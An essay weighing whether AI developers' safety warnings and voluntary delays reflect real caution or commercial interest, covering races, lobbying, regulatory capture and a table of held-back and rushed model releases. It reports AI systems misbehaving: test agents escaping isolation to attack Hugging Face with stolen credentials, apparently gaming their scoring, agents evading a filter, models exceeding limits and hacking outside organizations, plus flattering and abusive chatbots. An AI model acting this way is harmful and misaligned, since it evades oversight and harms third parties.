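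On the tables' scale, a company that is cautious while its rivals race probably gets well over 1. It may not get more than it would by racing, especially if it is cautious every time. But an executive who claims to have had no choice about a particular launch usually did have one, even if the alternative was expensive.

Recursive self-improvement could change this. If each AI system speeds up work on the next, a six-week lead might grow, and the market would start to resemble the winner-takes-all race in the model. Amodei thinks this process has begun. That makes the argument from competition more worrying for the next few years than it was for Google in 2021, when there was hardly any race.

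### "Somebody else would do it"

An executive can justify almost any risk by pointing to a rival. If developer A says that developer B would release a dangerous model anyway, and B says the same about A, both may be right, and both models go on sale. Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, with clauses that let them loosen safeguards if a rival does.

The excuse also holds only if A's release keeps B's model off the market, which often doesn't happen. Suppose A's new model would carry a 1% risk of disaster and B's would carry 2%. If A's release kept B's model off the market, it would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. But if B releases its model anyway, the risk with both is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%, so A has made things worse. In the race model, the first AI ends the race, so the winner's risk does replace everyone else's, but real companies keep releasing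 models after a rival has.

People who say that only competition stops them from slowing down should welcome a halt that applied to everyone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei has said that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely, and those reasons would remain even if China joined the pause. So competition is only part of why Anthropic keeps going. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find that out.

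### Who made the race

The companies helped create these payoffs. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT gave Google a reason to lower its own standards. Amodei and his colleagues added another competitor when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In the race model, with µ at 2, e at 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from zero to a third. That figure shouldn't be taken as a real-world estimate. Anthropic's founders would answer that they also made their rivals more careful, but the founders still bear some responsibility for the number of competitors.

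Companies' own decisions also affect how much a delay will hurt them. Anthropic could slow down more easily if it hadn't committed to spending so much on computing. That commitment may have been sensible, since a developer without chips has little influence, but some of the commercial pressure on Anthropic in 2027 will come from contracts its own executives signed in 2026.

This weakens the claim that character doesn't matter. An executive who can't escape a prisoner's dilemma alone can still avoid making it worse, and can support laws that would bind their own company as well as its rivals.

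### Washington and Beijing

Such a law lacked the political support it needed in autumn 2026. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. The first complaint had some basis, because the plan would keep American restrictions on chip exports to China.

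Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Congress imposed a 90-day wait on each new generation of models and Chinese developers faced no delay, that lead would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the wait would stop a new model from helping to build the next one, but human researchers and older models could keep working. Mowshowitz also doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

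The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks this large need more than an agreement among democracies, and proposes a United Nations process for verifying what developers do. Such a process would be harder to negotiate than an American law, and Amodei warns that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement. The two governments have taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

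A domestic law could still help considerably. Most of the companies discussed here are American and compete mainly with one another, so a law binding all of them would also restrain the rival that each cites most often. Until Congress passes one, a developer that wants to be careful has to accept some loss, and how much it will accept depends on the people who run it.

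## The view that safety warnings serve the companies' own interests

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar, thinks the leading developers want a law binding every developer because it would protect their business. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that takes Sacks's side, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new major airline into the American market.

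Sacks called losing control of superintelligence a legitimate worry but thought Anthropic had exaggerated it well beyond the evidence. He could be right about motives even if AI is quite dangerous, and a company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes.

### How a warning can pay

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how capable the model is. This claim is harder to discount than an ordinary boast because the company seems to be acting against its own interest by turning buyers away. The critical blog Tech Trenches traces the practice from 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, to April 2026, when Anthropic kept its model Mythos from the public. Such warnings should impress customers less once they can try the model themselves.

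Rules can also hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Sacks made this argument again on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The Townhall column adds that liability, unlike the cost of an audit, grows with what a product does, and that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay without mentioning product liability.

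Large developers may worry most about open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. These models are cheap, and their makers would find some safety rules very hard to follow because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it "very suspicious timing" that American companies asked to slow down just as these models were undercutting their prices. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, thinks many of the companies' concerns are "very genuinely held" but doesn't want governments to let the companies form a "safety cartel".

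The companies' complaint about open weights is partly right, though, because people can remove the training that makes a downloaded model refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, who teaches ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the potential for misuse outweighs the benefit to security researchers.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests that large developers don't generally expect regulation to protect them. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have bound the biggest companies and exempted most of their rivals. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill but signed a lighter one, SB 53, the next year. Anthropic endorsed that bill, while OpenAI urged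 Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or European ones.

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials to weaken parts of the European Union's draft AI Act while Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act, and Meta refused.

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise. But the filings don't show which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied on AI safety oversight and on antitrust protection for sharing information in the third quarter of 2026. Those subjects match what Altman was asking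 for in public, but a company that wanted weak oversight would have listed them too.

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching its own bill on Capitol Hill. According to Tech Trenches, a leaked draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have pre-empted, or overridden, state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which critics said included parts of SB 53. Amodei has called federal pre-emption "too blunt", and Anthropic funds a group that campaigns against it.

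After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would update the pre-emption language, and the proposal in Amodei's November essay left states free to pass stricter laws. Anthropic may have been offering a compromise it thought Congress could pass, but it was asking for less in private than its chief executive was in public.

### Which candidates they paid for

Leading the Future, the largest political committee in the fight over AI regulation, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). An affiliated group campaigns for one national standard in place of state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's main donors and later signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. OpenAI says he and his wife gave the money personally, and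 they reportedly backed out of a pledge to double their donation.

Anthropic has made two gifts of $20 million to Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that the money not go to elections, as Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), though such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. Meta split its money among four committees that favour lighter regulation and got some of it back during the summer, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Google and Meta supplied most of the money for California Leads, which says it promotes no particular issue but backed moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones (Los Angeles Times, *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats*, 2026).

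The table also includes lobbying figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Political money from the company or its leaders | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | At least $40 million to Public First Action, and $1 million from Amodei to its network | Infobae, Reuters, Sledge |
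| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $25 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future | Infobae, Reuters |
| Meta | $5.9 million | $65 million to four committees, which refunded $25 million | Gold, The Daily Beast |
| Google | Usually more than $3 million a quarter | With Meta, most of the funding of California Leads, which spent $17 million | UA.News, Los Angeles Times |

The two networks clashed hardest in a New York Democratic primary over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written AI safety rules. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million opposing him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. By 20 October, groups wanting stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on congressional races and Leading the Future had spent about $34 million.

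This spending counts against the simplest version of the capture argument. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could afford audits more easily than almost any other company, yet it paid to elect people who would regulate AI lightly. The president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, has also funded opposition to strict rules. That opposition is hard to explain if strict rules would help companies that sell closed models and hurt only those, like Meta, that have given models away.

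### The listing and the essay

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. To a critic, talk of danger appeared to have raised the share price.

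The blog Tech Trenches argues that AI companies' safety warnings in 2026 always came close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's first slowdown essay, for example, appeared ten days before Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic had so many of these events that it could hardly have avoided them. By the blog's dates, the company released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 91 days from September to November, 70 fall within eleven days of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would have had a 77% chance of appearing that close to one.

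The share price is also hard to interpret. MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. They had already risen about 11% on the Friday before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). However, joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100.

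Investors also had other news to consider. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubted them. The delay was also partly public already, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it was putting off a training run for more than a month.

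The rise suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, but it can't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83 a share, so the day's gain was roughly $260 billion. If the delay had cost $3 billion, the price would have moved by about 0.2%, too little to notice.

The essay could not have raised the price Anthropic got for its shares, since the company had already sold them. It could have helped holders of up to 303 million restricted securities, who might be free to sell from 15 December. That gives some insiders a motive, but it isn't evidence that Amodei acted on it.

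### Warnings without products, and warnings with costs

Altman and Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI before they had AI products to sell. Altman wrote in 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), on how AI systems could cause accidents, before he joined OpenAI. So it's hard to believe that they invented the danger to sell chatbots, though they could later have found a sincere belief commercially useful. A company may also need money before it has a product. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

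The Townhall column cites as significant that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, funds groups whose leaders spread the news of Coxon's resignation. But Coxon was attacking Anthropic, among others. In November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. This criticism makes it less likely that Anthropic's investors are funding a publicity campaign for the company.

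Anthropic's safety positions have also cost it government business. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The company warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" and deter customers, Nolan reported.

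This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose money for a principle, but weaker evidence about the warnings of catastrophe, because the company was refusing particular uses of its models rather than asking for a slowdown.

A safety rule that enriches established companies may still be worth having, so the fact that they profit from it doesn't show whether it is justified. Suppose that each year a testing rule lets large developers charge customers an extra $500 million, costs $200 million to follow, and destroys $200 million of value by discouraging start-ups. Suppose it also cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.9%, which is worth $1 billion. The $500 million only moves from customers to companies, so society comes out $600 million ahead. If the rule cut the chance only to 0.97%, the reduction would be worth $300 million, and society would lose $100 million.

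### Telling the motives apart

A developer that wants to capture its regulator should favour rules that reach its smaller rivals, while one that fears its own models should accept rules that bind it first and exempt companies that can't build anything comparable. Anthropic's draft bill counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

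Anthropic could raise the threshold a hundredfold and still restrain itself and its closest rivals. The safety argument for a lower threshold is that a model somewhat behind the best can still be dangerous, but Anthropic would have to make that argument and show where the danger starts. Amodei's November proposal does better on this test because it would cover only developers at or near the frontier.

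Companies' attitudes to liability are also evidence of their motives, because a lawsuit costs the most to the company whose product did the harm. Sacks accused the companies of wanting a government approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei later wanted to leave developers open to lawsuits, which would be strange if he mainly wanted legal protection.

Sacks proposed his own test in September. If Amodei and Altman found their unreleased models so frightening, he wrote, they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Both men's companies have since delayed some training without waiting for a law. But Sacks had also argued that, after the attack on Hugging Face, slowing down was good business because customers want reliable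 models. By that reasoning, a delay is a costly signal only if it loses the company more money than it brings in.

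## When developers held back and when they hurried

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in 2026, though no law required it. Such a delay is evidence that a company cares about more than money only if a company that cared only about money would not have accepted the loss.

A six-week delay is stronger evidence that a developer is sincere about safety when a selfish developer would be less likely to delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or purely selfish, and that a sincere developer would hold back a doubtful model 80% of the time. If fear of bad publicity would make a selfish developer hold back 60% of the time, a delay raises the chance that this developer is sincere from 50% to only 57%. If a selfish developer would hold back just 10% of the time, the chance rises to 89%.

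### Four questions about a delay

The answers to four questions help to show what a selfish company would have done:

1. What did waiting cost? Anyone will accept a free delay. The cost that matters is the one the company expected when it decided, which may be far from what the delay turned out to cost.
2. Did a rival already offer the same thing? If so, customers could leave, and waiting was more expensive. It also protected the public less, because people could get a similar model elsewhere.
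3. Did the delay come before or after an incident? After an accident even a selfish company wants to find the fault and calm its critics.
4. Can anyone outside confirm it? Training runs start late for many reasons, such as a late delivery of chips, and a company could call an ordinary slip a safety measure.

The same questions apply to releases that went ahead too soon, where the cost is what the company would have lost by waiting. The last four rows of the table list such cases.

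| Case | Cost of waiting | Rival already there? | Incident first? | Can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | Almost none | No, though a copy appeared within months | No | Yes |
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Probably billions of dollars | No, then ChatGPT | No | Partly |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | Probably not | No | Yes, except for the cost |
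| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Weeks of training | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sales of a new model | Yes | Yes | The missing release, but not the test results |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Unclear | Hardly |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Some early sales | Yes | Yes | The limits, but not the reason |
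| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 to January 2027 | Weeks of progress, partly recovered | Yes | Yes, though Amodei says none prompted it | Hardly |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next | Perhaps a few days of progress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot, February 2023 | A head start on Google | Yes, ChatGPT | No | Yes |
| OpenAI compresses GPT-4o's safety tests, 2024 | Launching ahead of Google's conference | Yes | No | Through leaks |
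| OpenAI releases a flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Almost none | Yes | No | Yes, OpenAI admitted it |
| xAI lets Grok make sexualised images of real people, January 2026 | Little | Yes, with stricter filters | Yes | Yes |

Two of these cases are weak evidence. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so it also helped his argument. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon that month with restricted initial access, Business Today reported. A developer might restrict access because a model is dangerous or because the company doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

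### Waiting with nobody ahead

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it said that people might use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, and released only a small version. It published larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay protected the public only until August, when two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy. Anyone could check which versions OpenAI had released, but the delay cost it almost nothing because it had no product to sell, so the case shows only that a developer was willing to try caution when it had little money to lose.

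Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude was much more expensive. The company had about 50 employees when it finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022. Amodei kept testing it internally, partly because he didn't want to set off a race, and ChatGPT appeared about three months later. TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it wasn't totally clear-cut.

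Saying that Anthropic gave up billions by delaying Claude relies partly on hindsight. Nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how many people wanted a chatbot, and Google, with far more data about the public's habits, had guessed wrong. But Amodei knew that a release could make his company rich and famous, and he kept waiting after ChatGPT came out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he put the whole delay at roughly six months and explained that Anthropic had been unsure of the model's safety properties. Claude went on sale in March 2023, so Anthropic held back a working chatbot for more than three months while a rival gained millions of users, even though it had no public accident to answer for.

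A start-up of 50 people may have needed part of those months to build a product that could handle paying customers. Most of the story also comes from Amodei and his staff, though a paper Anthropic's researchers published in April 2022 gives it some independent support by describing a capable chat assistant they had already trained. The delay is still the strongest costly signal in the table, but it comes from a company with few customers and no public shareholders.

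Anthropic's Mythos model is a test of whether the company would do something similar once it was big. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of hacking, and gave access only to selected users. Amodei wrote in October, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

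Outsiders can confirm a fair amount of this. They could see that Mythos wasn't on general sale, and METR's test of an early version in March showed that it was better than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already selling. METR measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. The result was at least 16 hours for Mythos and about 12 for Opus 4.6.

It is harder to confirm that Anthropic lost revenue by restricting Mythos. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, although Mythos was not on general sale for most of the quarter. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, or Anthropic might not have had the chips to serve a larger model to everyone. The restriction was also imperfect, because an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

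Fear of losing customers doesn't easily explain why Anthropic held Mythos back. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software serves its users well, while the danger falls on strangers, so Klein and Leffler's reasoning about repeat business gives a company little reason to withhold it. Fear of blame is a better explanation, because investigators might well have traced a wave of break-ins to Anthropic, and lawsuits would have followed. A selfish company with a lot to lose could therefore have made the same choice, especially when no rival was selling an equal model.

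### After Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, without reaching the outside world. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

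Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own agents. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, as Kahn (2026) noted when the company gave details on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

The pause reveals little about OpenAI's motives, because a selfish company would probably have paused too. OpenAI's test environment had failed, and running more agents in it risked a second break-in while politicians and reporters were watching. The pause does show that OpenAI could stop expensive work when it wanted to. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the big run.

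On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. This pause was much broader than the one in August, but it too came after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so OpenAI shelved its model just as its closest competitor had a new model to sell.

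The case of Google's early chatbots left open whether a developer would still wait if it had a finished model, a serious doubt about it, and a rival already selling something similar. OpenAI did wait with GPT-6.1 Astra, under conditions close to these. Its decision counts against any executive's claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

OpenAI may also have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, since it might delete their files or break into their suppliers' systems, so the decision protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public. Another accident after that summer would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it launched a cheaper model instead. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will refuse to ship a model it can't control, but weaker evidence about what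 it would do with an obedient model that was dangerous to other people.

### Anthropic's delay, announced twice

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to make its weights harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to secure the weights and improve alignment.

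These are probably the same delay. Both concern pretraining a new frontier model, both are meant to protect the weights, and six weeks is more than a month. The blog Tech Trenches treats them as one, but this is its own inference, which Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed.

Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October, before the November start, so the filing may simply have described a decision to miss that date. Or Anthropic may already have postponed the run once, say from September to November, and then postponed it again, in which case the model is more than six weeks late. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* describes a pause in training, which suggests the run had already begun, but the filing refers to delaying the start.

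If the two are the same, Anthropic made one sacrifice and got credit for it twice. But the sacrifice is also easier to believe, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, though it is scornful about nearly everything else in the announcement. Anthropic also warned investors in the same prospectus that such delays could cost it revenue and let competitors get ahead.

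Anthropic had already slowed down a little on its own, which complicates Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. But spending a month or two on better safeguards is a much smaller commitment than a general slowdown, so he could still be right that Anthropic wouldn't undertake one alone.

Half of the earlier rough estimate for a three-month delay is $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion in revenue, less than 1% of the cash Anthropic had after its share sale. Even this may be too high, since Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller research projects were continuing and would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers could still buy everything already on sale, and Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November.

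Self-interest also explains part of the delay. A model's weights are most of what an AI company owns, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its training. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Any company that found so many problems would want time to fix them. The work on alignment is better evidence of concern for other people, though a better-behaved model also sells better.

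Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted the decision, the Associated Press reported. But in July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organizations. Its prospectus described four models that reached outside systems after a testing partner mistakenly left them connected to the internet. One found a stored password, gained administrator access to someone else's system and obtained a person's private data, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic then suspended some hacking tests and some of its riskier training. Amodei's statement may be accurate, since the delay was largely about keeping thieves out and these accidents involved models reaching outside systems, though by then every large developer also had reason to appear careful.

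Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, which only it will judge. The transfer of staff is harder to fake. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to work on alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If the transfers weren't real, more than 100 people would know, and AI companies have not been good at stopping employees from speaking out.

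Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety research, is a weaker signal. If a new model made researchers 20% faster than the old one did (an invented figure), they would do 14 days' work during the wait instead of the equivalent of 16.8, a loss of less than three days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and it does give people some time to study a new model before it helps build another. But Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't mention anyone who checks those decisions.

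Anthropic has also faced pressure to hurry. A week after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, three sources said the company was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later. No one has reported that it shortened its tests, so this is evidence of competitive pressure but not of carelessness. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

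### Releases that came too soon

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". Within days the chatbot was threatening some users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft not to rush. The harm was small, and Microsoft fixed the worst problems in about ten days, partly because everyone could see them.

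OpenAI's hurry over GPT-4o was less visible. It launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date that executives had already chosen. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had brought the launch forward to beat Google.

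It is unclear whether longer tests would have changed the decision. The Post described tests for catastrophic dangers such as help with weapons, and a month of those might have revealed nothing about what the model would say to a lonely teenager. But when a company sets the launch date first and then fits the tests in before it, a bad result can change the company's plans only with great difficulty.

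The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is more puzzling because OpenAI had almost no reason to hurry. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people in their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company admitted that releasing the update was "the wrong call." Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

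Waiting another week would have cost OpenAI very little, so greed doesn't explain this mistake well. The company trusted its measurements of what users liked over the judgment of people whose job was to notice problems. It had also recently begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have made the flattery worse. Customers' approval helped mislead the company, whereas people who trust reputation to keep developers careful expect customers to punish bad products. Robinson's complaint that OpenAI finds problems after release fits this case better than the claim that companies put profit before conscience.

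Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's xAI, did more obvious harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Other developers' image tools already had filters against this. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and only in mid-January said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

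Users requested the images using photographs of other people and got what they wanted, so xAI had little to fear from unhappy customers. It backed down under pressure from governments. This is the externality described at the start, with victims who could be identified within hours.

### What the record leaves out

Developers have held back most readily when no rival was selling anything similar or when an accident had just embarrassed them. Since ChatGPT's release, most of their voluntary delays have lasted weeks. The main exception was Mythos, which had no obvious equal on the market. Developers have hurried when a competitor was about to launch, but also when almost nothing was at stake, as with the flattering update.

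Since the first Claude, there has been no confirmed case of a developer withholding a finished, obedient and popular model for months because of a danger to strangers, while a rival sold a similar one. Mythos posed a danger to strangers but had no equal rival, and GPT-6.1 Astra had a rival but its fault was one customers would have noticed. Such cases may have been rare, and a developer that faced one and released the model anyway would have had little reason to tell anyone.

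A company that delays a model for safety can publicize the delay, but one that cuts its tests short keeps quiet. Suppose developers delayed ten models for safety and rushed thirty, and the public heard about nine of the delays and three of the rushed releases. Caution would seem three times as common as haste, when the reverse was true. The table has nine cases of restraint and four of haste, but because of this uneven disclosure, it can't show which happens more often.

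This bias has exceptions. OpenAI published its own account of the flattering update, while the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from a newspaper. Developers presumably also postpone some launches over safety worries without saying so, and a release that seems reckless only because it ended badly may have gone through the same tests as a dozen that ended well. But bad news usually takes longer to become public. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed the break-ins in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

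## Whether written promises held when they became expensive

A written promise is supposed to be harder for a developer to drop than a voluntary decision to delay a model, because anyone can compare the promise with what the company does. That comparison is most useful when keeping the promise costs money, since even a selfish company will keep a promise that costs it nothing.

A company breaks a written promise when it acts against it while it is still in force. If the company changes the promise first, it can't strictly be accused of breaking it. Other promises are too vague, or concern matters too well hidden, for outsiders to tell whether the company kept them.

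### Eight commitments to the White House

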